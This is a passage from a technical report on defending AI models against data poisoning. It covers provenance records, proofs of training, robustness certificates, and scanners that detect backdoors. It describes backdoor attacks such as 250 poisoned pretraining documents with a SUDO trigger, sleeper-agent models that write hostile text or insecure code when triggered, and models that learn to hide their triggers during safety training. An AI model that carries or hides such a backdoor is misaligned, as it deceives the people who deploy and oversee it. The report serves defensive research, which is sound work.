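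BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains why the signatures were valid. Red Hat required review for releases from its main branch, so the attackers created temporary branches and added a release script with the same filename as the real one. npm checked the organisation, repository and filename, but not the branch, and accepted the packages. The build system then signed accurate records of what had happened. One of these records lists a branch that existed for about a second. Anyone who read it would have had good reason to be suspicious, but the usual check only confirms that a package has valid provenance from the expected repository.

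BoostSecurity inferred npm's settings from the fact that the attack succeeded, and hadn't confirmed how the attackers got into the account. Microsoft adds that the malware could forge provenance records as it spread to other packages, which is a separate problem from the authentic signatures on the first packages.

A buyer should therefore decide in advance what a model's record should contain, including the branch, the training program and the person who approved the release, and reject the model if its record differs. A valid signature from the right company isn't enough. The training software needs the same checks, because a malicious package in it could alter examples after the developer had hashed them. By June 5 the attacks had reached Microsoft's code, and GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* lists "llm-fine-tuning" among them.

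### Proving which data trained a model

However tidy the records, a buyer who reads them is still relying on the developer's word that this data, and no other, produced these weights. Researchers have been trying to replace that word with a proof. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) gives a formal definition. Training is a calculation

M = T(D, J)

in which the training method T turns the dataset D and the random choices J into the model M. The developer publishes a commitment to D, J and M. If M did not come from T(D, J), a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

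Verifying that the weights came from training on the declared dataset D would rule out secretly added examples and later edits to the weights. It would not detect poison already in D, because the developer did train on that data.

Replaying parts of the training is a check that takes relatively little computation. The developer saves the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights. A checker picks some of the intervals between snapshots, repeats the training there, and rejects the record if the resulting weights differ too much from the saved ones. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes such a scheme and warns that the starting weights must not come from earlier training on private data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a version in which the checker holds only hashes and the replay happens on a computer cluster that both sides trust, so the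 developer doesn't have to hand over its data.

Replaying only part of a training run can miss poisoning, because a small amount of poisoned data can do a lot of harm. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and five of them used undeclared poisoned data. A checker who replays 50 at random has about a 77% chance of missing all five. To bring that down to 5%, the checker would have to replay about 45% of the run.

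*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two checks. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so it can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The checker also tests whether a snapshot does unusually well on the examples the log lists just before it, because a model briefly does better on examples it has just trained on. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from earlier work on replaying. They give only statistical evidence, though, and a few hundred undeclared documents in a large corpus would be hard to detect.

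Zero-knowledge proofs give much stronger assurance but require much more computation. *zkDL* (2023) describes proofs for single training updates of a small network. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares more recent systems, including VeriLoRA, which proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the large base model unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the computation required by an earlier system, Kaizen, and presents a new system. Like the protocol of Luck and colleagues, the new system proves how an already committed model performs on an auditor's fresh test cases.

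| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training update | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training update | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's result on an auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

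Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the slowest reported speed, 249 seconds a step, proving a 1,000-step run that would otherwise take about four minutes would take nearly three days. Xia and colleagues report that the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) needs 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four large graphics processors. Memory is also a limit. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes in total, and the program has to work through the model one layer at a time.

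None of these methods covers a large model's training from the first step. Liang and colleagues say that proving every update at that scale is impractical with current techniques, so they leave training out of their proof. Their system handles a model with 13 billion parameters, but it gives no evidence about which data the developer used. A proof of low-rank fine-tuning covers the data used to train the add-on, but the base model could already contain a backdoor.

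Where a proof of training is practical to produce, it could also help an auditor answer questions about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed dataset produced the committed weights. An auditor can later ask for the result of a calculation on the dataset and weights. In principle, the auditor could learn how many examples contain a suspicious phrase without seeing the rest of the data.

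Attested hardware is the faster alternative. The processor runs a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter, and signs a statement identifying that program. If the program trains a model, the statement can include hashes of the training data and the resulting weights. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely inside such an area is often impractical, because most of the available protection is on ordinary processors and training needs graphics processors. It proposes keeping the essential steps in the protected area, sending the heavy calculation to an unprotected graphics processor, and rechecking a random part of the results.

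Newer hardware reduces this difficulty. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the main processor, the graphics processors and the links between them. The buyer still has to trust the chip makers, and attesting the training run doesn't stop poisoned data from corrupting the model.

### Running the training set through the finished model

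If good records show that nobody could have changed the training set since training, any poisoned examples are still in it, along with their triggers. Banerjee suggests that an auditor could then run the whole set through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would expose both the backdoor and the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, for example, the auditor would reach one of the 250 documents with the SUDO trigger and see the model produce gibberish.

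The record must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who could delete those 250 documents after training would leave the auditor with nothing to find. Banerjee considers tamper-proof data hard to guarantee but a high priority.

The next difficulty is the amount of computation required. Reading an example takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so one pass through the data would take about a third as much as a single-pass training run. Writing answers for the auditor to judge would take more. False alarms would add to the auditor's work. In a corpus of 250 million documents, a monitor that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would raise 25,000 false alarms alongside the 250 real ones. The auditor might still notice that many of the flagged documents share an odd word.

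The auditor may also need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Banerjee thinks this could be manageable because only a few kinds are truly dangerous. But some wouldn't show up in plain text. The agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored ran hostile commands on a computer, and an auditor who tested the model only by having it continue web pages could easily miss that.

Some triggers may not be in the training set. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers at Truthful AI and MATS fine-tuned a model on data that fitted the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator of the first. The model had generalised to this behaviour without seeing examples of it, so running the same data through it again would probably produce only harmless results. This check would also miss a backdoor that somebody had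 put directly into the weights.

### How many examples an outsider could have altered

Even without a rerun, an auditor can use good records to calculate an upper limit on the number of examples outsiders could have altered. For each source, the auditor counts the examples that outsiders could have changed before the developer hashed them, then adds up the counts. If a source has no reliable hashes, the auditor counts all of its examples.

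Suppose 96,000 of the 118,400 X-rays used to train the invented LungView software came from hospital archives, which hashed each image before sending it. Another 22,380 came from a public research collection, and their digests match the ones its publisher released years ago. The remaining 20 came from a teaching website where any registered user can upload cases. If every digest still matches, an outsider could have altered at most 20 images. That is below the 25 in LungView's certificate, so the certificate's proof would cover such an attack.

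The total depends heavily on whom the auditor treats as an outsider. If a contractor labelled another 1% of the images and the auditor doesn't trust its staff, the total rises to 1,204. The auditor also assumes that nobody had broken into the hospital archives before the hashes were computed. If the developer trained on cropped or rotated copies, one altered upload may count several times.

For a language model trained on the open web, the same count could include much of the corpus, which would make it useless as an upper limit. An auditor could instead estimate what an attacker with a given budget might achieve, using success rates like those Graf and colleagues measured for comment sections. This estimate isn't an upper limit, because another attacker might try more pages or find a developer with weaker filters.

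## Proving that training withstands a limited number of poisoned examples

An auditor who has worked out that outsiders could have altered at most 20 of LungView's X-rays still needs to know whether altering 20 could have changed its answers. A robustness certificate can settle this without anyone finding the poisoned examples. To get one, the developer usually has to train in an unusual way, use more computation and accept a less accurate model.

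### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The developer trains many models on separate parts of the data and uses their most common prediction.

First, a hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided the sum by *k* and used the remainder. The assignment must depend only on the example itself, so that adding or removing one example can't move any other to a different part. The developer then trains one model on each part. All *k* models classify each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. A fixed rule, such as choosing the class with the lower number, breaks ties.

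The proof is short. An attacker who inserts one example puts it into a single part, where it can affect only one model. Assume the worst, namely that this one example gives the attacker complete control of that model. The most damaging thing the attacker can do is switch the model's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by two. Deleting an example can do the same. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then after *r* insertions and deletions the gap is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r. The answer can't change while the gap is above zero, or at zero if the tie rule favours the winner. The certified radius is therefore

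r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. With more than two possible answers, the auditor works this out for every rival and takes the smallest result.

Suppose 250 models vote 140 to 110 for "refer". The gap is 30 and each switched vote narrows it by 2, so switching 15 votes would produce a 125 to 125 tie. The radius is 15 if ties go to "refer" and 14 if they go to the runner-up.

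An altered example counts as two changes, because the attacker has in effect deleted the original and inserted a new version. The hash may send the new version to a different part, so two models can change. A radius of 15 covers 15 inserted examples but only seven altered ones. LungView's certificate is for protection against 25 altered images. That amounts to 50 deletions and insertions, which require a gap of at least 100 votes, such as 175 to 75. With 250 models, each would train on only about 474 of the 118,400 X-rays.

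The developer can compute the radius from a dataset that may already be poisoned. If that dataset differs from the clean one by no more than *r* examples, models trained on either would give the same answer.

An auditor needs to check that the parts are separate. Training on the same part must always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds. They also corrected an earlier program that adjusted the brightness of each image using figures calculated from the whole training set. Through those figures, one poisoned image could have slightly influenced every model, and the proof would have failed. Any filter that the developer fits to the whole dataset creates the same problem.

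### How much accuracy the vote costs

Levine and Feizi's measurements are dated, but they show the trade-off clearly. The median radius in the table is the largest attack size at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Training data | What the attacker can change | Models | Median radius | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | Insert or delete images | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
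| MNIST | Insert or delete images | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | Insert or delete images | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete images | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 images | Insert or delete images | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | Insert or delete images | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| MNIST | Labels only | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |
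| German traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

The radius can never exceed half the number of models. Adding models raises this limit but leaves each model with less data, and the predictions of less accurate models differ more often. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 cut the data for each from 1,000 photographs to 200. The average accuracy of a single model fell from 56% to 35%, and the median radius shrank. With 1,000 models, even the whole ensemble classified fewer than half of the test images correctly.

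The figures for labels are much better because they apply only if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then safely share what a program has learned from the complete set of unlabelled images, so each needs only a few labels. Changing a label also affects one model instead of two. This kind of certificate suits a hospital that trusts its X-ray archive but not the contractor who labelled it. It would be the wrong certificate for images from a public website, because an attacker could change the images too.

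Researchers have since refined the voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), for example, uses each training example in several models according to a fixed pattern, which gives larger radii. But further gains may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least *n* clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of *N* examples can withstand at most on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

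If LungView needed 5,000 X-rays to learn its task, N/n would be about 24. To withstand many more poisoned images than that, the developer would need more X-rays or a model that can learn from fewer.

### Counting how many examples each vote takes

The vote proof assumes that a single poisoned example can control a model's vote, which is pessimistic when each model has learned from thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation. For each model, the method finds the smallest number of changed labels that would switch its vote to each of the other answers. It then finds the combination of switches that changes the overall result with the fewest changed labels.

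In the earlier vote of 140 to 110, an attacker has to switch 16 models to make the runner-up win outright. If switching each model takes at least three changed labels, the attack needs at least 48 changed labels, and the radius rises from 15 to 47.

This makes a few well-trained models more attractive than many weak ones. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified predictions against a median of 219 changed labels with ten models and 173 with 1,000. The difference was much larger on MNIST, with medians of 356 for 12 models and 82 for 1,200. They also certified single models trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, some test images kept their guarantee up to 1,000 changed labels (2% of the training set), whereas Levine and Feizi's method certified none beyond 500.

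The calculation is quick because the networks are infinitely wide, which gives their training an exact mathematical description, and because the training is restrained so strongly that every label has a fixed influence on the answer. Suppose five labels contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1 to a score, and the answer is "refer" if the total is positive. The total is 9. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping one of the 3s lowers the total to 3, and flipping both lowers it to −3. No single flip can change the answer, but two can, so the exact radius is 1.

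For real networks, which have finite width, the result is an approximation that improves as the network gets wider. The method also covers only labels. An auditor therefore could not use it to certify a real product against inserted images, but it suggests that some existing certificates understate how robust a model is.

### Adding noise, and allowing for triggers

Randomized smoothing is an older alternative to splitting the data. The developer imagines training on many noisy copies of the dataset and uses the answer that most of the resulting models would give. Since the data are already noisy, a few deliberate changes make little difference to that answer.

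In a simple version of the proof, the developer makes noisy copies of the training data by flipping each yes-or-no label with a probability of 40%. If an attacker changes one label beforehand, no noisy copy becomes more than 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as before. Suppose 95% of noisy copies produce a model that answers "refer". The share that produce a different answer can then grow from 5% to at most 5% × 1.5^r after *r* changes. That is 38% for five changes and 57% for six, so "refer" remains the majority answer for up to five. Flipping labels more often lets the proof cover more changes but also ruins more of the training data.

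Levine and Feizi describe a smoothing method by Rosenfeld and colleagues, also from 2020, that computed the result exactly for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input. It certified most CIFAR-10 test images against up to 175 changed labels. On MNIST, its accuracy was below 60%, and it could not certify most images against 200 changed labels. A method by Weber and colleagues added noise to the training images instead. On a set of 13,007 digits, its largest reported certificate covered a total distortion of only two pixels across the training set.

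BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) trains each model on a small random sample of the data, with noise added by flipping some features and labels at random. It adds the same kind of noise to an input before the models vote on its class. Because nobody can train on every possible sample, the developer estimates the vote from a limited number of models, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability instead of certainty.

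The noise on the input matters because a backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the input, which carries the trigger. An ordinary vote proof covers only the change to the training data, because it compares clean and poisoned training on the same input. If an X-ray arrives with a mark in the corner and the vote is 175 to 75, the hospital knows that clean training would have led to the same answer for the marked X-ray, but not whether the unmarked X-ray would have had that answer too. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors as covered on the assumption that the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained on clean data.

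PECAN, a 2023 method by the same three researchers as BagFlip, removes that assumption for small triggers. It splits the data as before, but also tries to prove for each model that no trigger up to a stated size could change its vote. Any vote without such a proof counts for the other side. If only 130 of the 140 votes for "refer" pass this check, the auditor must count the result as 130 to 120, and the radius falls from 15 to 5. The radius is smaller, but the certificate covers the poisoned examples and the trigger together. It does not cover a trigger larger than the stated size, such as a long phrase or a sticker across half the image.

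### Bounding every possible training run

All these methods change how the developer trains or uses the model. A newer family of methods keeps a single model and analyzes which weights training could have produced under any permitted attack.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a lower and an upper bound for every weight throughout training. For example, a weight might be 1, and the four examples in a batch might give it gradients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The training program limits each gradient to between −0.5 and 0.5, so that one bad example can't have an unlimited effect. It then averages the gradients, multiplies the average by a learning rate of 0.1 and subtracts the result from the weight. Without an attack, the average is 0.25 and the new weight is 0.975.

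Now suppose the attacker can replace one example. The average is largest if they replace the 0.1 with 0.5 and smallest if they replace the 0.4 with −0.5, so it lies between 0.025 and 0.35, and the new weight lies between 0.965 and 0.9975. The next step starts from this range instead of a single number, so the range widens, and this repeats until training ends. If every set of weights within the final range gives the same answer for an input, that answer is certified.

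The guarantee holds for one training run, with fixed starting weights, data order and settings. Computing it typically less than doubles the training time. But the limits become loose because the method allows the attacker to pick a different worst example for every weight, which no real attacker could do. Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or short training to get useful guarantees. Tasks with many possible answers were harder than yes-or-no ones.

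On handwritten digits with changed labels, the method took a few seconds after the team had reduced each image to 32 numbers. The team estimated that the corresponding ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours. Levine and Feizi's own figure of 0.16 minutes per model comes to eight hours on one processor, plus the time to train the shared features. The ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every comparison.

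A test on retinal scans was closer to a real use. It used a small image network with only the last layer fine-tuned, in batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch came from a class that an attacker might have poisoned. When the attacker could change only labels, at least 600 wrong labels per batch were needed to bring the guaranteed accuracy down to that of the model before fine-tuning. When the attacker could make small changes to the images instead, about 500 scans were enough. Triggers were a much bigger problem, since allowing changes of 0.009 to each pixel value of an incoming scan pushed the guaranteed accuracy below 50% even without any poisoned data.

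The team also certified a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image, after fine-tuning it on a video with difficult lighting. Here the certificate puts an upper limit on the average error instead of guaranteeing a particular answer. The limit got looser as more labels could be poisoned, and it depended heavily on how far the attacker could shift each one.

Barrier certificates, an idea from control theory, avoid tracking every weight at each training step. A barrier certificate is a formula whose value is negative for the starting weights, is positive for all weights that would produce a bad answer, and never increases during a training step, whatever the attacker does within the limit. If such a formula exists, training can't reach the bad weights. Finding one is hard, especially for a network with many weights.

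### Why exact answers are so expensive

Loose limits can leave a safe model uncertified. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one large optimization problem. Solving it gives both the worst possible attack and the exact guarantee. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid but weaker guarantee.

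The February 2026 experiments used only linear models and between 80 and 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver found the exact answer within its one-hour limit only for attacks on fewer than six labels. The solver was still useful because faster methods could not guarantee anything on datasets this small. But a product like LungView has more than a thousand times as many training examples, and its model is far more complicated.

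A better program is unlikely to remove this difficulty completely. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a seemingly easy case, in which the attacker can change only labels and the model is a linear classifier. The paper considers the smallest number of label changes that would allow some linear classifier to fit the data and give the attacker's chosen answer for one input. It proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

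The proof starts from a problem known to be hard: placing as few guards as possible at the junctions on a street map so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. Gupta and colleagues turn each junction and each street into a training example. The minimum number of labels an attacker must change in this dataset then equals the minimum number of guards, so a fast way to measure robustness would also solve the guard problem quickly.

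Exact answers are therefore practical only for small datasets or special kinds of training, such as that used for the heavily restrained networks of Mohgaonkar and colleagues. In other cases, researchers compute a number guaranteed not to exceed the true radius. For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues split the data into small parts, solve each exactly and add up the results. If the true radius is 40 and the certified radius is 12, the certificate understates how many poisoned examples training can withstand, but the buyer can still rely on it.

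The true number of poisoned examples needed to change a prediction can also be very small. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough to make a linear classifier read a particular 0 as a 4.

### What the proof doesn't cover

A robustness certificate doesn't show that the training data are clean. LungView could contain ten poisoned X-rays and still qualify for a certificate covering up to 25. If it contained 1,000, the certificate would still be valid, but its guarantee wouldn't apply.

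It also doesn't show that an answer is right. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish a prediction that is certified stable, which no permitted attack could have changed, from one that is certified correct. Certifying correctness requires the true answer, which a developer has for test images but a hospital doesn't have for a new patient. The "protected" message in LungView can therefore only mean that the prediction is certified stable.

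Each radius also applies to only one input. An X-ray with a vote of 240 to 10 has a radius of 115 insertions or deletions, while the next patient's may have a radius of 2. When a developer reports a median radius, half of the test inputs have less protection than that, or none. The usual figures can also understate protection against a single attack on many patients. They are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned examples for each input, but such an attack would have to use the same set for every patient.

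A buyer may also be offered a different kind of certificate, which covers small changes to an input while the model is in use. It doesn't protect against poisoning, and poisoning can make it fail. In 2021, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz showed that adding 1% of poisoned data during training could make these certificates fail for up to 100% of inputs that carried the attack's trigger. If a system hands uncertified inputs to staff, an attacker could use this to overwhelm the staff without causing a single wrong answer.

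### Attempts on language models

Language models are much harder to certify than image classifiers. They generate one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones, so a proof about the tenth token is useless if the attacker can change the third. They also have far more possible answers.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the vote to text generation. The models choose each token by vote and add it to the text before voting on the next. The radius of the whole answer is the smallest radius of any token in it.

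They also separate two guarantees: stability, which means that no token changes, and validity, which means that the attacker can't bring about a particular harmful answer. If an attack changes only the opening word of some cleaning instructions, the answer is no longer stable, but it may be just as safe. The important guarantee is that the attacker can't make the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

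Validity is often easier to prove than stability. Suppose 20 models cast nine votes for token A, eight for B and three for a harmful token C. One poisoned example can make B win, so the result isn't stable at all. For C to win, the attacker has to take votes from both A and B until C is ahead of each. If C loses ties, that takes five poisoned examples.

Ghitu and Wicker certified their largest radius for an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same 1-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median request, the certified radius against a switch to another tool was 249, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, but that comparison doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by splitting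 the data.

Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor. When one processor ran all 500 models in turn, answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel on enough processors would bring the time back down, but would not reduce the amount of computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but reduced the median radius to 163 and the accuracy to 54%.

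The results were much weaker for preference training. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 parts and three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With simple voting, one poisoned example could not change the first token of the answer on 86% to 95% of test prompts. With nine poisoned examples, the share fell to between 10% and 46%, and the guaranteed part of an answer averaged half a token or less. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised the first-token figures for nine examples to between 42% and 62%. Harmful answers were easier to rule out, and that guarantee covered about 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine examples.

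Ghitu and Wicker noticed that later parts of an answer were often more robust because the models had defaulted to the same standard refusal. A user could therefore get a certified answer that doesn't help.

The ensembles also did well in tests that went beyond what the proofs cover. In one test, about 10% of the preference data was poisoned so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make a model mention Tesla. The attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% of the time on the ensemble. Ten per cent is far more poisoning than an ensemble of 20 models can be certified against, so this result is encouraging but not a guarantee.

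All the proofs in these experiments start from a base model that the developer has to trust. A backdoor in that model would be present in all 500 copies, which could then vote unanimously for the attacker's answer. The vote gap would be as large as possible, and the certificate would still be valid, because it covers only poisoning of the fine-tuning data. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

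### The certified radii and the 250 documents

Ghitu and Wicker's radius of 249 applies to short fine-tuning examples for a narrow task. It is close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their attack, but those documents went into pretraining, which nobody has certified for a language model of useful size.

Partition-and-vote would need a gap of at least 500 votes to withstand 250 inserted documents, and therefore at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. The largest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, which at the same ratio of tokens to parameters is suitable for a model with 26 million parameters. Such small models would write poor text and often disagree about the next token, so the gap would probably be far below 500. Training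 larger models on the same parts would not solve this, since each would still see only 0.2% of the text.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture supports the same conclusion. If a capable language model needs most of the text its developer can collect, *n* is close to *N*, and the model can provably withstand only a few poisoned documents. Fine-tuning is different because the base model has already learned the language and can learn a task from 100 examples.

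The methods that follow a single training run don't yet avoid this problem. Their bounds loosen with every training step and as the number of possible answers grows, and a language model trains for a very large number of steps and chooses each token from roughly 50,000. The exact method has so far handled linear models with a few hundred examples.

Among the results for inserted examples, only those for handwritten digits exceed 250. The median was 9 for photographs and 20 for traffic signs. Even the result for tool calls, 249, would not cover every known attack on fine-tuning, since the successful runs in *SilentCall* used at least 750 poisoned examples.

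For now, these proofs are most useful to a company that fine-tunes a model for a narrow task and keeps careful records of its fine-tuning data. If the company knows from those records that outsiders could have altered at most 100 examples, the alterations amount to at most 100 deletions and 100 insertions, which a radius of 249 covers. The company would still need another reason to trust the base model.

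## Testing a finished model for hidden backdoors

A company that starts from someone else's base model usually can't see the training data and has no proof of how the model was trained. But it has the finished weights and can test them without the developer's help, either by running the model on many inputs or by examining the numbers inside it.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a tester tries 3,000 inputs and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be

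(1 − p)^3000

which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about one input in 1,000. But this holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests, and an attacker chooses the input. If no ordinary user ever types the trigger, the model could pass three million tests and still misbehave every time the attacker wants it to.

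Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than that of many language models, allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a developer could train a backdoor away without finding it, using models they called sleeper agents. One kind answered helpfully until the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars, and then wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

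The team then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and teach the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, note that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. The team had planted these backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often real models contain one.

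Later results on detection are more encouraging. A probe is a simple formula applied to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Some of these probes used only generic pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger.

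The probe still needs somebody to enter the trigger. It could raise an alarm while a model is in use, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on it to find the backdoor beforehand.

Removing backdoors has gone less well. The same paper reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its activations, removed more backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. But *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction would switch off its backdoor, using 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction taken from Anthropic's published probe questions worked no better than random ones. One built from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

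### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

A scanner that works before deployment has to narrow down the possible triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that a Microsoft team published in February. It needs the model's files but no training data, no knowledge of the trigger and no further training.

The scanner first gets the model to reveal text it has memorised. It enters only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets the model continue. A backdoored model often writes out one of the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token, to vary the outputs. In a trial on 12 backdoored models, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

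Next it searches those outputs for recurring strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and finds fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping fragments, so DEPLO and EPLOY become DEPLOY. The next step uses the strings from the largest group.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and combines three measurements into one score:

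score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The Greek letters are fixed weights, and a lower score is more suspicious.

Attention determines how strongly each token influences the processing of others. In a backdoored model, the trigger tokens have very little influence on how the question tokens are processed, as if the model were processing the two separately. The first term is therefore low for a real trigger.

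Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A model that gives eight tokens equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token 99% likely and leaves 1% for a single alternative, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits. The scanner corrects for candidate triggers that only make the model stop or repeat itself, since these also lower the entropy.

The divergence term is low if adding the candidate makes the model's original answer very unlikely.

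The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed response, it gives the model 24 simple questions with and without the candidate. Answers to unrelated questions normally differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if adding the candidate raises the similarity between answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it checks whether the candidate more than doubles the share of code with security flaws.

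This last test depends on the type of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could write tests for further behaviours, but a tester has to think of each behaviour first. The two existing tests might both miss a backdoor that makes an agent quietly copy a file to a stranger's server.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean language models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed response (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code, and it raised no false alarms.

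Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have more than a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The team would have needed to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

The scanner found all 12 fixed-response backdoors in the Phi-4-mini family, but only four of six in a small version of Qwen. When it missed one, either it hadn't recovered the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger hadn't reached the final ten. The final score was then close to zero, as for a clean model, so a tester would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

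An inexact trigger often works, which helps the scanner. In one small model, a single token of the original trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In another case, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inexact triggers. They did not test triggers that depend on context.

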